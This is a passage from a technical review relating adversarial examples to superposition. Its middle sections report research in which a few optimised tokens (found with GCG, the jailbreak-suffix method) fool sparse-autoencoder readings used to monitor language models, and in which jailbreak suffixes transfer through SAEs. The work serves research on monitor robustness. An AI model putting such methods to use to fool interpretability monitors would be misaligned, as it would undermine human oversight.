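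Suppose wⱼ overlaps by 0.2 with each of ten other features, whose directions are perpendicular to one another, and the bias is −0.5. On an ordinary input, two of the ten are present with strength 1. They contribute 0.4, so the entry stays off. An attacker who raises all ten by 0.06 adds another 0.12, and the entry switches on even though feature j is absent. This attack adds a vector of length 0.19 to an activation vector of length 1.41. In a language model, one new token that fully activates a third feature would also switch the entry on.

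A decoder that searched for the features that best explain h could avoid this mistake, because the ten features reproduce the vector exactly without feature j. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the standard encoder cannot always match such a search. If two or more features can be present at once, the encoder must misidentify the features in some inputs, even where compressed sensing guarantees that another method can recover them.

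In a ReLU encoder, the ReLU is linear while feature j is present, so an exact reading requires wⱼ to be perpendicular to every other feature that can occur with it. Meeting this condition for all features takes as many dimensions as there are features. The theorem shows that errors must occur, but not how large they are or how easily an attacker can cause them.

O'Neill and colleagues call the shortfall the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) also describes the encoder as a fast approximation whose output can differ from the best sparse code. Searching for that code does not remove all risk. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) uses the encoder gap, a margin between the entries in a sparse code and those left out. When this gap is small, a small perturbation may still add an entry to the code.

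### Changing the readings with a few tokens

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each: a TopK SAE at layer 20 of Llama 3 8B and a JumpReLU SAE at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B. They tried either to move the readings away from those of the original text (an untargeted attack) or to make them resemble those of an unrelated text (a targeted attack). Both kinds of attack could apply to the whole set of active entries, which the group calls the population level, or to one entry. The attacker could append a short suffix or replace a single token.

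The researchers chose the tokens with a version of GCG, the search method behind many jailbreak suffixes. Because a threshold gives little useful gradient, they guided the search with the SAE's values before the threshold, then checked which entries each candidate actually switched on or off. They added "The previous sentence is about" after every text and read the SAE at the final token, so that the activations would reflect the text's topic.

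The table shows results for 100 pairs of sentences, each pairing one about the arts or humanities with one about science or technology. The first two rows give changes in the overlap between sets of active entries, and the remaining rows give success rates.

| Goal | Llama 3, suffix | Llama 3, replacement | Gemma 2, suffix | Gemma 2, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce overlap with the original text | −89.1% | −84.6% | −85.5% | −79.8% |
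| Increase overlap with the unrelated text | +74.5% | +29.2% | +68.8% | +31.9% |
| Switch on an entry active for the unrelated text | 55.9% | 59.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Switch off an entry inactive for the unrelated text | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Switch on one of the entries with the lowest readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Switch off one of the entries with the highest readings | 22.9% | 34.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% |

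The changes in overlap must be relative. The paired sentences already shared about 31% of their active entries, so a rise of 74.5 percentage points would take the overlap above 100%. A relative rise of 74.5% takes it to about 55%. Li and colleagues attribute the row of zeros to dead entries, which no input can activate.

In a revised version, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, the group limited the attacks to changing or adding one token and tested more SAEs and data sets. One token could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text, or cut the overlap with the original to 20–30%. The group concludes that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring language models without further processing.

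### Three explanations of a changed reading

There are three reasons why a reading might change under attack:

1. The model's features really changed, and the SAE reported the change correctly.
2. The relevant feature stayed the same, but interference from other features pushed the encoder's reading across the threshold.
3. The SAE's dictionary never matched the model's features. An entry labelled "French" might respond to a mixture of French and formal style, for example, and switch off when only the style changes.

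Li and colleagues argue that their attacks mainly affect the SAE and leave the language model almost unchanged. In the first version of the paper, they let the model complete its summary of each sentence and used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the content had changed notably. It found no notable change for 93% to 100% of the attacks. In the revised version, they trained linear probes to detect one broad property per data set, such as whether a news title was about business. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

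These checks are too coarse to rule out the first explanation. An SAE computes its readings from the activations alone, so the readings cannot change unless the activations do. A linear probe measures only one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. A summary can keep the same topic while many specific features appear or disappear.

Some published examples look like real changes in meaning. Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in a headline about declining sales raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%. The edited headline could well be about sport, so the new readings may be correct. Other examples are harder to explain this way. Inserting "Ethereum" into a request about insider trading raised its overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%, although the two texts have no obvious connection.

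The attacks also kept much of their effect when Li and colleagues transferred them between models, whose SAEs have different dictionaries. An attack that exploited accidental overlaps in one encoder should transfer poorly, so this result suggests that the attacks really changed the models' activations. However, an odd token may disturb the readings in any model, which could also explain the transfer. In deeper layers, untargeted attacks worked better and targeted ones worse, a trend that Li and colleagues attribute to the language models rather than the SAEs.

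The study's strongest evidence that the SAEs are unreliable comes from a control without an attack. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the active entries stayed the same. The synonym should hardly have changed the meaning, so real changes in the features are a less plausible explanation here. However, none of the individually selected entries switched on or off, which suggests that the instability is mostly in other, perhaps weaker, entries.

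### Experiments that tell them apart

An experimenter could keep the perturbed activations and the dictionary but replace the encoder with a search for the best sparse code, which O'Neill and colleagues call inference-time optimisation. If this restored the original reading, the error would have come from the encoder. The table compares this test with two others.

| Test | Features changed | Encoder error | Dictionary mismatch |
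|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best sparse code with the same dictionary | The reading stays changed | The original reading returns | Much of the activation may stay unexplained |
| Train several SAEs on the same activations | Matching entries change together | Matching entries may change together | The entry often has no match |
| Ask the model a question that depends on the feature | The answer should change | The answer should stay the same | The answer does not follow the entry |

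No single test is decisive. Even an exact search can return one strong feature when many weak ones are present, as in the attacked pentagon. The model may also answer correctly using a different feature.

Synthetic data would make it easier to separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, because the experimenter knows the true features. O'Neill and colleagues used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. In separate experiments, they gave the SAE either the true feature strengths or the true dictionary, so they could study the encoder apart from errors in the learned dictionary. More expressive encoders recovered the features substantially better with little extra computation. The inputs were random, but the same set-up could measure how much of an attack's effect comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary.

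Dictionary mismatch is common enough to take seriously. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting points, including two with about 32,000 entries each for a layer of Pythia 160M. Some entries in one SAE had no counterpart in the other, yet many of these were easy to interpret. An entry can therefore have a convincing label without being part of a unique list of the model's features.

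In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE entries respond correctly when a single attribute of an image changes. The experimenter then knows which reading should change, which helps separate a real change from a misreading. In SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries sometimes tracked these changes less accurately, but the result doesn't show whether the encoder or the dictionary was responsible.

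### Entries near the threshold

Even without an attacker, ordinary rewording can reveal an encoder's weaknesses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts that shared the properties of texts that activated a given entry. Many entries that seemed easy to interpret failed to activate on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that these were similar to the originals. On average, entries were less reliable in wider SAEs.

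Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trace many such failures to the cut-off in TopK SAEs. An entry can disappear because its own score falls to zero or below, or because other entries outrank it. They varied dictionary width and k separately in SAEs for GPT-2. When k rose from 32 to 128, the probability that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Changing the width shifted the survival probability by only about two percentage points.

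The language model and the texts were the same throughout, so this decline must come from the SAE. However, a larger k also admits weaker entries, which changes the set of features tested. Distance from the cut-off predicted failure well. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the entries closest to the cut-off and 0.6% of those farthest from it. An attacker would presumably also find the closest entries easiest to remove.

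Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty to keep entries that are active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts they had not used to design the method, the survival rate for rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The penalty produced no gain on Gemma 2 9B.

Most of the improvement also appeared on unrelated text. Across all active features, retention on true paraphrases rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between this and retention on mismatched paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. This work seems to be the closest anyone has come to training an SAE to resist attacks, but the tests used paraphrases rather than text optimised to change the readings.

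### From the SAE to the model

Unless the second explanation is correct, a successful attack on an SAE does not show that overlap in a decoder can be exploited. Even if it is correct, the error is in the SAE, which researchers attached to the model. The model's later layers may not have the same error, because they read the same activations with different weights.

If Li and colleagues are right that the language model was almost unaffected, their attacks caused errors in the SAE's readings but not in the model. If the model's features did change, the SAE's readings may have been correct. Neither case shows interference causing an error in the model. The unchanged summaries don't show that the model is robust either, since the attacks were optimised to change SAE readings and not the model's answers.

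*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) studies attacks on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by people and then use them to classify an image. Small pixel changes can alter the concept readings and, through them, the predicted class. These models learn from labelled concepts instead of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder discovers, so concept readings can be fragile for reasons unrelated to sparse autoencoders, and their fragility is weak evidence for superposition in general.

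Inserting an SAE into a language model makes the SAE's errors part of the model's computation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that jailbreak suffixes optimised with an SAE in Gemma 2 9B succeeded 18% to 44% of the time on the original model. The suffixes that succeeded therefore did not depend on the SAE's errors alone, although some requests may have succeeded without a suffix. Suffixes made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time through an SAE with about 11 active entries and 21.2% through one with about 310. Attacks that rely on many weak features would produce this pattern, but a very sparse SAE could also lower the success rate by discarding other information that the model needs to answer.

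*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports that SAE features can help detect adversarial images in models that process both images and text. Detection requires only that the readings differ between clean and attacked images, and such a difference is compatible with all three explanations.

To get evidence about the model itself, an experimenter would have to start with an attack that changes the model's answer. They would then find the best sparse code for the activations before and after the attack, using a dictionary that had passed the tests for mismatch. If the original features were still present at nearly the same strengths, and their small changes added up to the error in the next layer's readout, interference would have caused the model's error as well as the SAE's. The same analysis could show how many of the extra features that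 Gorton and Lewis counted in attacked images came from the SAE's encoder.

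## Superposition against the rival explanations

Researchers were explaining adversarial examples long before anyone proposed superposition as a cause. Gorton and Lewis believe superposition is enough, in theory, to explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of, though they accept that other causes may contribute. Older explanations cover many of the same phenomena, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations' predictions differ.

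### Many small changes in a linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w · x, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and an average weight size of q, the score changes by

ε · q · n

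The change to each pixel stays the same as n grows, but the change in the score keeps growing.

Suppose a linear model scores an image with 10,000 pixels, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attack with ε = 0.01 changes the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score also has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the attack moves it by two standard deviations. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.01.

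This example needs no superposition. The classifier has a single score and no hidden layer, so there are no feature directions that could overlap.

Linearity can also amplify an attack much more than overlap does. An attack of 2/255 on each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet input has an L2 length of 3.0, which is 388 times the change to any one value. Overlap among 1,000 evenly spread class directions in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18 would increase the attacker's effect on one class score by a factor of only 1.4.

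Goodfellow and colleagues tested the role of linearity by attacking a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the group tried to train deeper ones that resisted attack, they had high training error.

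Deep networks are not exactly linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM-attacked version lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more nonlinearity than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but approximate linearity could survive, because a path can cross many regions while the network's slope changes little. Ilyas and colleagues raise a separate objection, that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

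### Learning from mislabelled attacks

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to non-robust features, and their main experiment tests whether attacks contain these predictive but brittle patterns:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Perturb each training image slightly until the classifier assigns it to a chosen target class.
3. Label the image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
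4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

One version used random target classes. The other always used the class after the original one, so the visible object always pointed to the wrong answer.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
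| Attacked, shifted classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the labels in the last two rows look wrong to a person. The new networks must have learned something in the perturbations that also occurs in real images of the target class.

A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 perturbations with an adversarially trained network, clean accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for shifted classes. The network trained on the shifted classes had learned the visible objects, and 65.5% of its predictions matched the shifted labels. The 25.2% is well above chance, so some visible information about the target probably leaks into the perturbations. Such a leak cannot easily explain the 43.7% accuracy for shifted classes with a standard network, because visible information in that experiment favours the wrong answer.

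*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attack need not contain useful patterns. Nakkiran perturbed images so that one ResNet-18 predicted the target class while ten others, trained from different random starting points, kept predicting the original class. He then repeated the shifted-class experiment on CIFAR-10, limiting perturbations to 8/255.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the attacks | Match with shifted labels |
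|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His attack worked almost every time on the network it targeted but seldom transferred to others, and a new network trained on the attacked images learned almost nothing about clean images. Even when he used ordinary PGD, the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations, unlike the one Ilyas and colleagues trained. Their result therefore depends on how the experimenter makes the attack.

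Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also pointed out that the attacks that did not transfer between models were the same ones that models could not learn useful patterns from, as their explanation of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

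### Are the patterns real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary classification. They built one CIFAR-10 training set from the robust patterns a classifier uses and another from its non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set by four methods: ordinary supervised training, contrastive learning (which matches altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For the three methods that use no labels, they also trained a linear classifier on the network's activations afterward.

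Li and colleagues scored each result as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary images. The worst score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust patterns scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.074 with contrastive learning. They conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

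Much of this difference could come from how the data was built. Each image in the non-robust set mostly looks like a randomly chosen photograph, with only a faint pattern related to its label. When a method learns without labels, little in the training favors representing that pattern over the visible object. The low scores show that these methods miss the patterns, but not that the patterns are accidental.

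Li and colleagues also tested the claim that robust data alone can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust set gave 21.9% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary data. Li and colleagues found 18.9% at the same budget when they tested similar networks with AutoAttack. Under L-infinity attacks, the worst of the four training methods gave accuracy of about 1% or less. Data with fewer brittle patterns therefore helps, but the way a network learns and represents the data also matters.

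### High dimensions and tilted boundaries

Some theorists argue that the number of input dimensions alone makes robustness impossible. For certain distributions, every boundary between two classes passes close to a large share of the inputs, so a small step can cross it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such limits may exist but point out that adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on standard data sets. The number of dimensions therefore cannot explain why ordinary networks are so much less robust.

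Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples by the angle of the decision boundary. Training constrains the boundary only on the thin surface where natural images lie. Elsewhere the boundary can tilt until it runs close to that surface, so that a short step off the surface crosses the boundary. They attribute the tilt to overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues object that pure overfitting would not produce attacks that another network can learn the clean task from.

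Superposition could be one cause of tilted boundaries. In a linear readout, the boundary between classes s and t is perpendicular to w_t − w_s, the difference between their class vectors, so the overlap between those vectors helps determine the boundary's angle. Stevinson and colleagues therefore present their account as a complement to boundary explanations. They also expect that attacks exploiting interference will move inputs off the surface of natural images.

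### Five phenomena

The table gives each explanation's account of five phenomena. Gorton and Lewis list a sixth, that robust networks are easier to interpret.

| Phenomenon | Linearity | Non-robust features | Boundary tilting | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples exist | Small changes to many inputs add up | Networks rely on patterns that a small change reverses | Boundaries run close to the data | Interference from many features adds up |
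| They look like noise | The attack follows the signs of the weights | People cannot see the patterns | The attack leaves the surface of natural images | The attack mixes unrelated features |
| They transfer | Networks learn similar weights | Networks learn the same patterns | No clear prediction | Networks arrange their features alike |
| Robustness costs accuracy | Robust nonlinear models are hard to train | The network loses useful patterns | No cost if overfitting is the cause | The network stores fewer features |
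| Mislabelled attacks teach the clean task | The attack reveals useful weights | The attack contains patterns of the target class | Not expected | The attack contains useful features that interfere |

Linear classifiers are one exception to the superposition account, and Nakkiran describes another case where features are not obviously crowded. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised almost every label failed on nearly all test images with a change of 0.01 per pixel. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

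The task requires only one feature, brightness, so lack of space for features is an unlikely cause. The universal law of robustness already explains the result by the steep slopes needed to fit noisy labels, though one could also call each memorised image a feature and say that these features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis's explanation of why attacks look like noise is plausible for deep networks, but attacks can also look like noise in a model that has no hidden features to mix. Goodfellow and colleagues show the best perturbation for a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, and remark that a person would not readily connect it with either digit.

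Goodfellow and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between models. They attacked images of digits to fool a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, then tested a linear classifier on the same images. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier has no hidden features, so a shared arrangement of hidden features cannot explain its agreement with the maxout network.

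Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-class attacks made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks transferred more often to the architectures that learned the clean task better from this training. This fits the explanation that attacks transfer because networks use the same patterns in the data, but networks that use the same patterns may also arrange them similarly. In toy models, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more similar.

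Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Changing the training method alters both the patterns a network uses and how it arranges them, so this result does not favour either explanation.

**Loss of accuracy from adversarial training.** Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. A network could lose this accuracy by giving up brittle patterns or by storing fewer features, and in toy models the two happen together. Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered a maxout network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. This is compatible with the superposition explanation if digits need few features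 and the network has room to spare, but it also fits the view that adversarial training prevents overfitting.

**Learning from mislabelled attacks.** Gorton and Lewis explain this result by saying that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The pentagon model shows which part of such a combination is useful. Let its five features stand for five classes, and suppose an attack towards class 1 adds a small multiple of

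(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

If the targets are random, the original contents of the images average out, and a simple learner can associate each label with its average perturbation. It classifies a clean input by taking the input's dot product with each of the five average perturbations. For an input that contains only feature 1, the results are proportional to the same five numbers, so class 1 scores highest. The learner classifies all five clean single-feature inputs correctly.

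Now remove the target's own feature from each attack and leave only the interference. The scores become proportional to

(0, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

and class 1 loses to both of its neighbours. The learner gets every one of these clean inputs wrong. In this model, then, interference is enough to fool the original network, but a new learner benefits only from the part of the attack that really belongs to the target class. Superposition can explain the random-target experiment only by including the kind of pattern that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

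The calculation does not cover shifted classes. This simple learner would rely on the visible objects, which are much stronger than the perturbations, and so would predict the wrong class. No one has yet derived from either explanation why the deep networks of Ilyas and colleagues relied on the faint patterns instead.

Gorton and Lewis's claim therefore holds only in a weak sense. Superposition can contribute to all five phenomena, but simpler models produce several of them without it, and it explains what networks learn from attacks only when combined with patterns in the data.

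### Where the explanations are compatible

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, which includes a network's reading of a superposed feature. That reading may predict the label well on ordinary data, where little interference occurs, but indicate the wrong label after a small adversarial change to the input. This makes it a non-robust feature by their definition, even if a person can easily see the property it is meant to detect.

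Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that a feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them. The brittleness then comes from how the network represents the feature, so a different network trained on the same data might represent it robustly.

Nakkiran considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition too broad to be informative because, he argues, every robust feature has a non-robust function that agrees with it on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition also admits combinations of a useful robust pattern and a useless fragile one. But they say their experiments exclude these combinations, because a network trained on attacks that exploit them would not do well on clean images. In the pentagon calculation, for example, attacks that contained only interference taught the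 wrong answers.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes another link between the two accounts. A non-robust feature may respond to a small, highly predictive part of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the pattern is real, but an attacker can change it without changing the rest of the animal. Overlap inside the network could make the pattern even easier to exploit.

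### Depth and width

In 2023, a critic of the superposition hypothesis argued that experiments on network shape are evidence against it. If narrow layers force more superposition, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and co-authors had reported the opposite in a 2022 study of robust network architectures.

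Another researcher questioned the premise, arguing that two networks with the same learned features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. The critic answered that if a narrow layer carries as much information as a wide one, it must still hold more information per neuron. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether superposition describes a whole network or a single layer.

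The same finding could support either side, depending on how a network stores features across its layers. A network with L layers of width m has roughly Lm² parameters. Halving the width allows four times as many layers for the same number of parameters, which doubles the total number of neurons. Suppose the number of features stays fixed. If every feature has to pass through every layer, each layer has twice as many features per neuron as before. If different layers store different features, the network as a whole has half as many features per neuron.

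Depth also gives a network more steps of computation, which could improve robustness without changing the overlap. The finding counts against the simplest prediction, that narrower networks are always less robust, but judging the hypothesis from it would require measuring the features in each layer.

Features per dimension would be a poor measure for this purpose. In a ReLU layer without biases, doubling the weights quadruples the measure, although the network's predictions may not change. The toy model avoids this because it uses the same weights to store and reconstruct its features, which fixes the scale of the weights.

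### Predictions that differ

| Question | Superposition predicts | Rivals predict | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attacks fail once features stop overlapping? | Yes | No, if the network still uses brittle patterns | Yes in toy models; little change in ViTs when only the last layer widened |
| Do attacks change the scores of unrelated classes according to their overlap? | Yes | No specific pattern | Yes in ViTs, most clearly with narrow last layers |
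| Can attacks teach the clean task? | Only through the target's own features | Yes, if attacks use non-robust features | Yes for PGD; no for Nakkiran's attack |
| What must two networks share for attacks to transfer? | An arrangement of features | Similar weights or patterns | Both receive support; no image experiment separates them |
| Does the accuracy cost disappear in a wide enough network? | Yes, if crowding causes it | No, if accuracy depends on brittle patterns | No direct test |

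The toy result in the first row is weaker evidence against the rivals than it seems. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, every input number is real evidence for its class, so the data contain no brittle pattern that a person would ignore. The design therefore excludes non-robust features as a cause.

An experimenter could use Stevinson and colleagues' image networks to test superposition against non-robust features. The clean accuracy of their ResNet-50s for CIFAR-100 hardly depends on the width of the last layer. The experimenter could make mislabelled adversarial images with the networks that have the narrowest and widest last layers, then train new networks on each set. If attacks on the narrow network rely more on interference, the networks trained on them should classify clean images less accurately, even when both sets fool their original networks equally often. If both kinds of attack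 rely on the same brittle patterns in the data, the new networks should be about equally accurate whichever set they were trained on.
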